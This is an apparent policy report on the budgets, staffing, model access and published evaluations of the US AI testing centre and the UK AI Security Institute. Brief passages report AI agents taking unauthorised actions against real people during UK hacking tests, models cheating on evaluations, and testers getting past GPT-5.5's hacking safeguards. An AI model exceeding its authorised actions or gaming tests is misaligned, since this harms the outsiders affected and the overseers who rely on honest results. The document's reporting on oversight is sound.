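The sequence of directors is much better documented than the number of staff. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had taken office. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked somebody else. The article was corrected because an earlier version said Burns would leave the centre. ABC News wrote that the department hired and then fired its director, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counts Burns as a director who resigned on request.

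MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, says the reason was that the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

Whether Burns served for a few days or not at all matters little to the centre's work, but the reported reason for losing Burns could matter more for recruitment. The people who know most about testing advanced models tend to work at a few companies, and a researcher at one of them might hesitate to move to Washington if a political quarrel with a former employer could end the job in its first week.

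The department's second choice was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department did not say so in April, when its spokesman called Fall the centre's "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Both statements could be true, but an official explaining a sudden resignation has a reason to call it planned.

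Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting director. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). He was sworn in as NIST director on 30 June, three weeks before Fall's departure became public. The same Commerce official said Raman had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates to succeed Fall, and that the department expected to name one in the "coming weeks". On 8 November, almost 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that Raman was still acting director.

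An acting director who also runs all of NIST has little time for a small centre within it. They can approve a test that staff have already planned, but may reasonably leave larger decisions, such as whether to start a new line of research or who should lead a team, to a successor. Candidates for senior technical posts may also wait until they know who their boss will be.

The teams can still keep working for some time without a settled leader. In March 2026, before Burns or Fall arrived, the centre's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented a full programme of tests to NIST's advisory committee. A few months later, two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing as before (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). Both were anonymous and spoke before Fall resigned, but their account fits with the centre still adding staff pages in June.

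The evidence since July is weaker. ABC News reported that the centre "has experienced departures", but did not say how many people had left or how senior they were. In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the centre to the White House. If all three were technical, they would make up between 8% and 25% of a technical staff of 12 to 40, and a larger share of those with the experience to lead a test.

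## Budgets and computing power

The estimate of 12 to 40 technical staff at the US centre depends partly on a budget of about $15 million for 2026. Politicians, officials and think tanks have also mentioned $10 million, $20 million, $27 million, $55 million, $84 million and $100 million for the centre, but most of those amounts were never available for it to spend. The UK institute's budget is simpler, but the institute also quotes £1.5 billion for computing, which is not part of that budget.

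### Requested, appropriated and spent

An American agency's money goes through several stages. The president requests a sum. Congress may authorise a programme, which sets out how much it could receive but provides no money. Congress then appropriates money, which the agency can commit, or "obligate", by hiring someone or signing a contract. Requests and authorisations show what somebody wants, but only appropriated money can pay a tester. Obligations show how much of that money the agency has committed.

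NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows how much appropriations and obligations can differ. Congress appropriated $51.0 million for all of NIST's AI work in 2025, but NIST obligated only $38.2 million. For 2026 Congress appropriated $56.0 million and NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million, mostly because it had money left from the year before. Appropriations therefore rose by 10%, while NIST planned to increase its obligations by 83%. The 10% figure is the better guide to later years because NIST can spend the leftover money only once.

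Staff shortages probably contributed to the underspending in 2025. The AI programme had 81 posts that year but only 67 full-time equivalents of work. NIST gives no reason, but its recent recruits expected to be dismissed in February 2025, and such dismissals would have left gaps like these.

It also matters whether funding recurs. Besides its appropriation, the US centre had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal agencies' technology. The loan was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 (October 2024 to September 2026). Such a loan can pay for software or a batch of test questions, but it is a poor way to pay a researcher who expects to stay for five years. The agency may also have to repay it. When the House Science Committee debated a bill on the centre in June 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed and then withdrew an amendment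 on the "reimbursement of loans".

### The $55 million that mostly went elsewhere

In January 2026 both houses of Congress passed a spending deal for the year by large majorities. It set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which members of the House sent to the appropriations committee's leaders that April, gives the same split. The rest was for AI research elsewhere in NIST. Some of that research may produce methods that the centre's testers can use, but the centre's director can't use the money to hire anyone. Giving $55 million as the centre's budget therefore overstates it by a factor of at least five and a half.

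A parent agency's budget can also move in the opposite direction from the institute's. For 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget from its 2026 total of $1,847 million to $854 million, a 54% cut. About $663 million of that total was for one-off projects that members of Congress had added, and without those the proposed cut is 28%. The same request would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million.

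Even official figures for the centre differ slightly. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, puts the request at $28 million, apparently by adding the whole $17.0 million increase for NIST's AI work to the centre's existing $11 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026) explains that about $0.9 million of that increase was an inflation adjustment for the AI programme as a whole, so $27 million is the better figure. However, the committee's paper mistakenly calls $11 million of new money for testing "a base of $11 million". The existing base is a separate sum of the same size.

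### The centre's funding since 2024

The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its appropriation therefore stayed the same through the change of president and the renaming in June 2025. If prices rose by 3% a year, it lost about 6% of its purchasing power over the two years.

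The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which argued in May 2026 for a much larger centre. IFP added half of the two-year loan to the $10 million appropriation. The government agreed the loan before the renaming, mainly to build tests and help federal agencies adopt AI safely, which is a narrower purpose than the centre's current list of tasks. IFP acknowledges this but counts the loan because the work is similar.

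Splitting the loan in half is a convention, and the actual payments may have been uneven. NIST's budget submission lists a $4.3 million transfer for "IT modernization" in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the loan fund, and no such transfer in 2026. If the $4.3 million was part of this loan, anywhere from nothing to $5.7 million could still have arrived in 2026. The centre's funding that year was therefore probably between $10 million and $16 million.

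### What Congress has decided about 2027

Congress hasn't yet decided on the request for $27 million. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). That version gives NIST's laboratories $725 million, close to the $729 million requested, which leaves room for a larger centre but doesn't guarantee one. The Senate committee's version didn't follow until November.

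Agencies are running on a stopgap funding law that expires on 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that the most likely outcome was another stopgap, possibly lasting until the end of March. A stopgap continues existing funding levels unless Congress writes in exceptions. The White House had sent a list of exceptions it wanted, and the ones Trapnell names, such as missile defence and fighting wildfires, do not include the centre.

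In December 2026 the centre is probably operating on about $10 million a year. The loan period ended in September, and unless some of that money is left, the centre has a third less to spend than IFP estimated for the year before. The loan period ended around the time of the second renaming, but the loan would have run out without it.

A late decision would also make a larger budget harder to use. If the stopgap lasted until 31 March and Congress then granted the full $27 million, the centre would have spent about $5 million in the first half of the fiscal year and have $22 million left for the second, more than four times as much. It could not recruit fast enough to spend it all. NIST assumed in its plan that the new posts would be vacant for an average of a quarter of their first year, even with the money available from October.

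The requested increase would create 34 posts, including five for AI research scientists, five for evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in hacking. None of the job titles refers to biology or chemistry, although the money is partly for biological and chemical threats, according to the request. Two posts for "physical scientists" might go to chemists. Of the $16 million in new money, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, with the added aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

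If it gets the increase, NIST also plans to publish eight reports on rapid tests of advanced models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Otherwise it plans to publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. Outsiders can compare these plans with later output. The same budget would forbid NIST to pay for publishing research unless a law requires publication or a federal agency approves it in advance. That rule seems to be aimed mainly at academic journals, and the centre can post reports on its own website at little cost.

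The pending bill to give the centre a basis in law would not settle the matter either. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported, which is $7 million less than the president requested for 2027. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the sum to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment. He told a hearing in July that the centre probably needed close to $100 million, though he thought nobody could yet know the exact figure. At the same hearing, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources".

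### How many people the money would pay for

IFP's cost model offers a way to turn a budget into a rough number of staff. It takes the $350,000 a year per person, adds 10% for other overheads, then adds 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% of the same total for computing. The cost per person is therefore

$350,000 × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = $454,300

The table divides the various sums by that amount. The column for computing is the 8% share.

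| Annual sum | Where it comes from | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | IFP's estimate for 2026, with half the loan | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $20 million | Pending bill | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" centre | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" centre | 185 | $5.7 million |
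| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 220 | $6.8 million |

The limited centre would run basic tests for the most serious risks and write basic standards, with little capacity to work with companies or foreign governments. The equipped centre would carry out every task the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. IFP consulted people at organisations that test models and compared its proposed staffing with theirs, so the figures have some basis, but they are still a lobbying group's estimate of what its preferred policy would cost.

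The staff column includes managers and support staff. IFP assumes six to ten technical people for each support worker, so 33 staff would include about 28 to 30 technical people. That falls within the range of 12 to 40 but doesn't independently confirm it, because the top of the range also came from IFP's figures.

The model may underestimate how many people a budget can pay for. IFP got its figure of $350,000 per person by multiplying a salary of $195,200 by about 1.8, the ratio of NIST's in-house running costs to its salaries. Those running costs may already include some of the overheads and computing that the model then adds. Without these additions, $15 million pays for 43 people, the maximum given earlier.

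NIST's own plans imply a higher cost per person. The $16.1 million increase for 2027 would pay for 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, or about $642,000 each. The new staff would earn less than IFP assumes, about $146,000 on average, but their pay and benefits would account for only a third of the money. Most of the rest would go on research contracts, equipment, services and running costs. At that rate, $15 million would support 23 people and $10 million would support 16. These staff numbers may be a little low, because a year of expansion probably needs more equipment than an ordinary one.

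The same budget could thus pay for 23 to 43 people, depending on how much goes to non-staff costs. The calculation also leaves out people paid by other agencies, and it can't show whether the posts are filled. It is most useful for ruling out staff numbers that a budget couldn't cover. For example, a centre with $10 million cannot employ 100 testers at American salaries.

The centre's budget line can also understate its funding. NIST's leaders have some freedom to move funds between laboratories, and 1% of the $844 million that Congress gave the laboratories in 2026 would nearly double the centre's appropriation. However, Congress may have intended the phrase "up to $10 million" as a ceiling. Other agencies can also pay the centre to test models for them. An increase from either source would appear in NIST's obligations before it appeared in an appropriation for the centre.

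### The UK institute's £66 million

The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has £66 million in funding per financial year, along with "long-term resourcing commitments". The figure does not come from audited accounts, but it is for the institute alone, not its parent department. Comparing it directly with the £100 million that the government promised the original taskforce in 2023 would wrongly suggest a cut of a third, because the earlier sum was start-up money and not a yearly budget.

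The UK institute's annual budget of £66 million is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is roughly what IFP thinks an equipped American centre would need, and more than eight times the US centre's appropriation. At IFP's American costs, it would fund about 190 people. The institute has over 100 technical staff plus its policy and operations teams, and British salaries are lower, so it probably spends a larger share on computing, contracts and grants than IFP's model allows. It has committed over £15 million to outside researchers, which would be about 23% of the budget if it all came from a single year. Such grants can lead to better tests but don't fund the staff to run them.

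IFP also claims that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of the government budget as the UK does. The £66 million does not appear to produce that number. In round figures, the British government spends £1.3 trillion a year and the US federal government $7 trillion:

£66 million ÷ £1.3 trillion × $7 trillion ≈ $355 million

British public spending includes local councils, so the US total could also include states and cities. That would raise the total to about $11 trillion and the US equivalent of the UK institute's budget to about $560 million. Counting only federal spending, a US equivalent of $850 million would require a UK institute budget of about £160 million.

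IFP doesn't show its calculation. It may have divided by the day-to-day budgets of British departments, a little over £500 billion, and multiplied by all US federal spending, which would give nearly $900 million. The federal total includes state pensions and debt interest, which the British figure leaves out. The corrected figure of $355 million weakens IFP's comparison but not its general point, because it is still about 35 times what Congress appropriated for the centre.

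### Priority access to computing

The UK institute lists "priority access" to over £1.5 billion of computing in two public programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. (Exascale machines do at least a billion billion calculations a second.) That sum is the value of machines the institute shares with other researchers. Priority access means its jobs can go ahead of theirs, but doesn't show how many jobs it runs.

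A hypothetical supercomputer with 5,000 AI chips running nonstop provides 43.8 million chip-hours a year. An institute could truthfully claim priority access to it whether it used 2% of those hours (876,000, worth about $1.8 million at $2 an hour) or 10% (worth about $8.8 million). The number of chip-hours used each year would be a much better indicator, but the institute's website doesn't give it.

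Public supercomputers are also unsuitable for part of the work. The institute can use them for its own research and for models whose weights anyone can download. But the leading American companies normally keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, which testers query over a network. If the institute pays for that use, it needs cash, and priority access to public supercomputers doesn't help. If the developer provides it for free, the size of the test depends partly on how much use the developer allows.

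The UK institute is in a better position than the US centre because it can train or modify a model for an experiment without spending its £66 million on chips. Under IFP's model, the US centre would have about $1 million a year for computing, or $0.7 million without the loan. These figures are assumptions about a well-run centre, since NIST's budget has no separate line for AI computing. The 2027 request does include $1.8 million more for equipment and $1.9 million more for communications, utilities and similar charges, and some of that could pay for chips or rented servers.

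### When a test stops too early

Computing power affects the results of a test as well as the number of tests. A model trying to break into a practice network runs a command, uses the result to select the next one, and repeats, and every step costs money. Testers therefore set a limit, and they usually count an attempt as a failure if the model reaches the limit before it gets in. With a higher limit, a model that was still making progress might have succeeded, though a stuck one would not.

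These invented results come from a test of 50 tasks with four attempts at each.

| Limit per attempt | Older model's success rate | Newer model's success rate | Cost of 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | 15% | $2,000 |
| $100 | 12% | 35% | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | 12% | 60% | $200,000 |

At the lowest limit, the newer model looks slightly better than the older one, but at the highest it succeeds five times as often. An institute that kept the $10 limit because it was adequate for the older model would miss nearly all of the improvement and tell ministers that little had changed.

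The number of attempts testers can pay for also affects what they find. If a model breaks into a network in 5% of its attempts, testers have a 23% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in five attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A criminal who needs to get in only once can keep trying, so the 92% figure may be closer to the real danger.

A flat budget can therefore buy less testing over time. With $1 million a year for computing, an institute could run this test 500 times at the $10 limit but only five times at the $1,000 limit. Longer attempts also require more staff time because they leave longer records. IFP points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed because of a faulty question. They also have to try the model with different supporting software, such as tools and instructions, to find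 the setup in which it performs best. This applies to the US centre, whose appropriation has been flat since 2024 while models have become much better at long tasks.

There are some reasons to worry less about the cost of testing. The price of a given level of ability has tended to fall quickly, so a test that costs $200,000 this year may cost far less next year, although testers will then need to examine a more capable model. They can run most tasks with a low spending limit and use the high limit for only a few. They may also be able to estimate the result at $1,000 from how scores rise between $10 and $100, but that is risky when a model suddenly becomes able to finish a task. The highest limit also isn't always the right one, because an ordinary criminal may not have $1,000 to spend on each attempt, though a foreign intelligence service can spend far more.

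Readers can check whether a published evaluation's budget held down the model's scores if the report gives the limit per attempt, the number of attempts and the scores at several limits. If the scores were still rising at the highest limit, the result is a minimum, and the model could probably do more with a larger budget.

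## Whether developers kept giving access to new models

Testers can do little with money and computing power if they can't reach the model, and they need the developer's permission to test one before its release. Access should be judged by what the developer did with each new model. Both governments have signed agreements on access, which officials cite as proof that they have it, but these are only promises about future models.

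### Five checks for each model

An outsider can ask whether the developer signed an agreement, and also whether it delivered the model, delivered it early enough, gave the testers deep enough access, and let them report freely.

A signed access agreement is easy to verify because both sides usually announce it, but it is the weakest evidence that a developer kept giving access. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models. Politico reported the following April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not let the UK institute test a model before release. The full texts of such agreements are rarely public, so outsiders often can't see whether one covers every new model or only those the developer picks. An agreement can also lapse without any announcement.

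The best evidence that a developer actually gave access is its system card, especially when compared with its previous one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, has two sections on tests by the UK institute, one on hacking and one on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out less than six weeks later and lists no such section in its contents. A missing section is a warning sign but not proof that access ended, because some tests stay private.

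The timing of access is harder to see. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, states its terms openly. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days and called the result preliminary (METR, 2026). Suppose testers need two of those days to get their software working with the model, five to run the tests and two to check for cheating. The developer then has one day to fix whatever they found. When an institute gets access late, it usually publishes its report well after the launch. Testers can get more time by accepting an earlier version of the model, but the final version may behave differently.

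Depth of access is how much of the system testers can examine. Testers with the least access can only send questions to the same product the public will get. Those with more also get a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and details of how the safeguards work. A report that gives refusal rates but no capability scores suggests shallow access. Depth can also vary within a single evaluation. The Decoder reported that the UK institute found a way past all the safeguards against hacking on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but that a configuration problem kept it from verifying how well the final version held up after OpenAI's fixes.

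The last check is whether testers can publish what they find. METR disclosed that it wrote the first draft of its summary, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. Readers can't tell what Anthropic changed, but they know it could make changes. If the only public record of a test is a paragraph by the developer, readers don't know whether the developer could edit the tester's account.

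The best sign that an institute can publish freely is a report that embarrasses someone. On 4 August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet during its hacking tests. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute named both models and admitted that its own test design had partly enabled the behaviour. It would have had strong reasons to disclose a security incident under any agreement, so the case doesn't prove that it can publish every ordinary result.

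### The American agreements

NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each gave the US centre access to the company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The centre and the UK institute soon tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December. Anthropic also credited both bodies with testing Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025, less than two weeks before the US body was renamed.

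Developers kept giving the US and UK institutes access to new models after both were renamed in 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it wrote in the system card that the US centre had received early access under a newly signed, updated agreement. The UK institute had early access too. A month later, Anthropic described its work with government testers in more detail. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises that account, in which the testers had extensive access, including models at several stages of development, configurations that were not public, and internal security information. They also tried to get around early safeguards.

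In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the centre's total to five developers, up from two at the end of 2024. It said that it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. NIST also said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This is good evidence that developers kept giving access, though it comes from the centre's own parent agency. Without a list of the models, an outsider can't tell how many tests each developer allowed or how many were finished before a release.

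Evidence from individual releases is scarcer after that. Anthropic's Opus 5 card has two sections devoted to the UK institute but none to the US centre. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that "US vetting organisations" had access to Mythos 5.1, but doesn't name the centre among them. A senior administration official said in September that the US reviews every new frontier model first. But the US has also had a framework for classified testing since August 2026, so the centre may not be the body doing those reviews.

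### The British arrangements

The UK institute relies on several overlapping promises for access to new models. The British government signed a memorandum with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute in February 2025, and another with OpenAI that July. Both are voluntary and mostly cover the use of AI in public services and the wider economy. They also mention cooperation with the institute on security, but counting them as two new testing agreements would overrate them.

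Google DeepMind made more specific promises in its expanded memorandum of December 2025. It agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute for joint research, and to publish some of the results together. The research covers ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI on its users, and its effects on the economy. Researchers with this access can study a model for months, which testers working to a launch date can't do. But a research memorandum does not commit the company to deliver each new model by a certain date before release. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 is better evidence of actual delivery, because Google named the UK institute there among the bodies with early access.

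By the summer of 2026 the UK institute was receiving models often. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists its scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same set of hacking tasks. These scores prove that the institute got the models, but not that it got them before release. It did have Opus 5 before release, since Anthropic published the institute's results in the system card on launch day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the institute also had deeper access to Mythos 5, which it tested with the model's hacking safeguards disabled. British access had clearly grown since the end of 2024, when the public record was thinner. That record included the two joint tests and an earlier British pre-release test of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic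 announced in June 2024.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

Some months earlier, the American government had begun to control who could use new models. In June it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic complied by shutting them down for all users. The government later lifted the controls. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) says that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

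Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave access only to selected American organisations. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had not submitted it to the UK institute. According to Business Matters, this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) noted that similar American organisations did get access. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, which was probably true but didn't address Mythos 5.1.

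OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same week, after the UK institute had tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's tests of alignment and of monitorability, which is how well people can spot bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. So in early September the problem seemed limited to one company, or perhaps one model.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) adds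 that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said American systems came first "because they're American companies" and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, by then the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had lacked access to Anthropic's model.

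*The Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's inclusion suggests that the restriction covered more than the two companies in Politico's report. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in *The Straits Times*, relies on *The Telegraph* for its account of the reversal. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when the story was published.

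Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two news reports of 24 September and 11 October. The request must have come before 24 September, and if it was also why the UK institute didn't get Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

### Which models went untested

Mythos 5.1 is the one clear case of a model that the UK institute didn't test before release. The evidence is the press reports, the missing section in the system card and de Zoete's acknowledgement. Its sister model, Fable 5.1, has the same weights and stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it from launch. The institute could therefore have tested Fable 5.1 after launch like any other customer, but in hacking and biology, where its use is restricted, it would have been testing mostly the safeguards.

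Anthropic's reason for holding Mythos 5.1 back is less certain. Butcher attributes the decision to an instruction from the White House. But the UK institute's security incident had come to light only five weeks before the launch, and Ticong reports that Anthropic responded by pausing some outside hacking tests. That pause could explain why the institute did no hacking test, but it can't easily explain why the institute also had no part in testing the model's alignment or its knowledge of biology, especially as METR and other outside testers did get access. The American-only launch doesn't fully explain it either, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations after a US government review, and the UK institute tested that model. A White House request fits the evidence best, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

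Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are harder to classify. Politico reported a request to hold back new models, but a developer could have submitted one before the request arrived or after the American review ended. The evidence therefore doesn't establish Kelly's claim, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that external evaluators "including" METR and Frontier Design tested the model, so others may have tested it too.

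METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5 before the launch, so outside testers were using the model by about 8 September. If the UK institute didn't test it, lack of time was not the reason. It is also unclear whether the institute tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released on 28 September, or the updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna, for which OpenAI published safety results on 7 October. Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT-6 updates came out between the two news reports.

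The table lists the evidence on major releases since late 2024. "Before release" means the developer or the institute publicly reported a test before release. "Unknown" does not mean that no test took place.

| Release | Model | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Before release | Before release |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Before release | Before release |
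| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Before release | Before release |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Before release | Before release |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Before release | Unknown |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview | Tested, timing unknown | Unknown |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Tested with hacking safeguards off, timing unclear | US government review; centre's part unknown |
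| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested with hacking safeguards off, timing unknown | Unknown |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Before release | Unknown |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not tested before release | American testers had access; centre's part unknown |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Before release | Unknown |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Unknown; White House had asked for a delay | Unknown |
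| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unknown; White House had asked for a delay | Unknown |
| 28 September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Unknown; during the interruption | Unknown |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (updated) | Unknown; during the interruption | Unknown |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Unknown; after the reversal | Unknown |

The American column is mostly blank after GPT-5, but NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the centre did far more testing than the column shows. The failure to publish may be the only problem behind the blanks. But with so little published, the public record would look much the same if developers stopped giving the centre their models.

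### A durable relationship, or a switch in Washington

On an optimistic reading, British access survived a serious shock that autumn. A minister lobbied in private and the White House gave way within weeks. Neither company said that it wanted to end the arrangement, and OpenAI had included the institute's tests in a system card as recently as 3 September. The UK institute and Anthropic both published investigations of the summer's security incident on 23 October, which suggests that they were coordinating and had not fallen out.

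On the other reading, access now depends on a government that is not a party to the arrangement. The White House needed no new law to interrupt that access. It reportedly sent the companies a request, though Butcher calls it an order. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, because in June the same administration had used export controls to close two of the company's models to foreigners.

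The second reading seems stronger, because the reversal was also decided in Washington. The reversal is evidence that developers were still willing to work with the UK institute and that British ministers can persuade the White House to change course, but it doesn't make it any harder for Washington to interrupt access again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think highly of the institute, similarly conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted.

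The American policy could reduce the time available for British testing even if the US government doesn't intend it to. Executive Order 14409 encourages 30 days of early access. If the American review takes 20 of those days and the UK institute has to wait for it to finish, the British testers get 10. If the review takes all 30, they get none, even though nobody has refused them access. Outside observers would see British reports arrive a week or two after each launch.

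A British law could give the institute a right to test models before companies sell them in the UK, which would help if a developer were reluctant to give access. It would help less if the White House ordered an American company to withhold a model, because the company couldn't obey both governments and could only delay its British launch until they agreed.

The next few releases are therefore better evidence than *The Telegraph*'s report of a reversal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, is an early chance to check. If the UK institute's access is back to normal, system cards from that date on should include sections on its tests, as the cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did. One card without such a section could have an innocent explanation, but several in a row from different developers would be hard to explain unless the institute had lost access.

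## Published evaluations and what their absence shows

System cards are the best public record of access, but developers write them. The institutes' own reports are better evidence of skill, because they show how staff ran a test, what scores they got and how they dealt with problems. These reports are easy to miss among an institute's other output. NIST, for instance, lists the US centre's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside a research agreement with a non-profit, a memorandum with the General Services Administration and two guidance documents, and only the test shows that the centre's staff had examined a new model.

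### What to count

A publication counts here as a named-model evaluation if it comes from the institute, names the model, and has the institute's own results on that model as its main subject. Other publications fall into four groups:

- trend reports, which pool results from many models;
- methods and tools, such as test software or sets of questions;
- guidance for companies and other testers;
- news about agreements, grants and appointments.

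Guidance can take as much skill as a test, but an institute could write it for years without touching a new model.

Some cases are borderline. In July 2026 the UK institute published research on how often models cheat in its tests. This counts as a published evaluation because it gave a rate for each of five named models. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports similar work at the US centre but breaks the results down by test rather than by model, so it belongs with methods.

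A report on three models counts as one report, and a joint report counts once for each institute. A corrected web page doesn't count as a new report. An institute's results in a developer's system card don't count either, because they are already evidence of access.

For each report, it helps to record the developer's country, the time between the model's release and the report, the risks tested, and whether the methods and numbers given are enough for anyone to check the result. The country shows whether the institute reports on its own country's companies, the ones that can complain to its ministers. The delay measures only how quickly the report was published, since the tests may have taken place before the release.

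### Thirteen reports in three years

AISI, the UK institute, published 97 blog posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. The table shows them alongside both institutes' evaluations of named models. Three undated posts from around the middle of a year could belong to either half of that year.

| Half-year | All UK blog posts | UK named-model evaluations | US named-model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
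| January–June 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| January–June 2025 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2025 | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| January–June 2026 | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| July–early December 2026 | 15 (to 26 October) | 4 | 2 |

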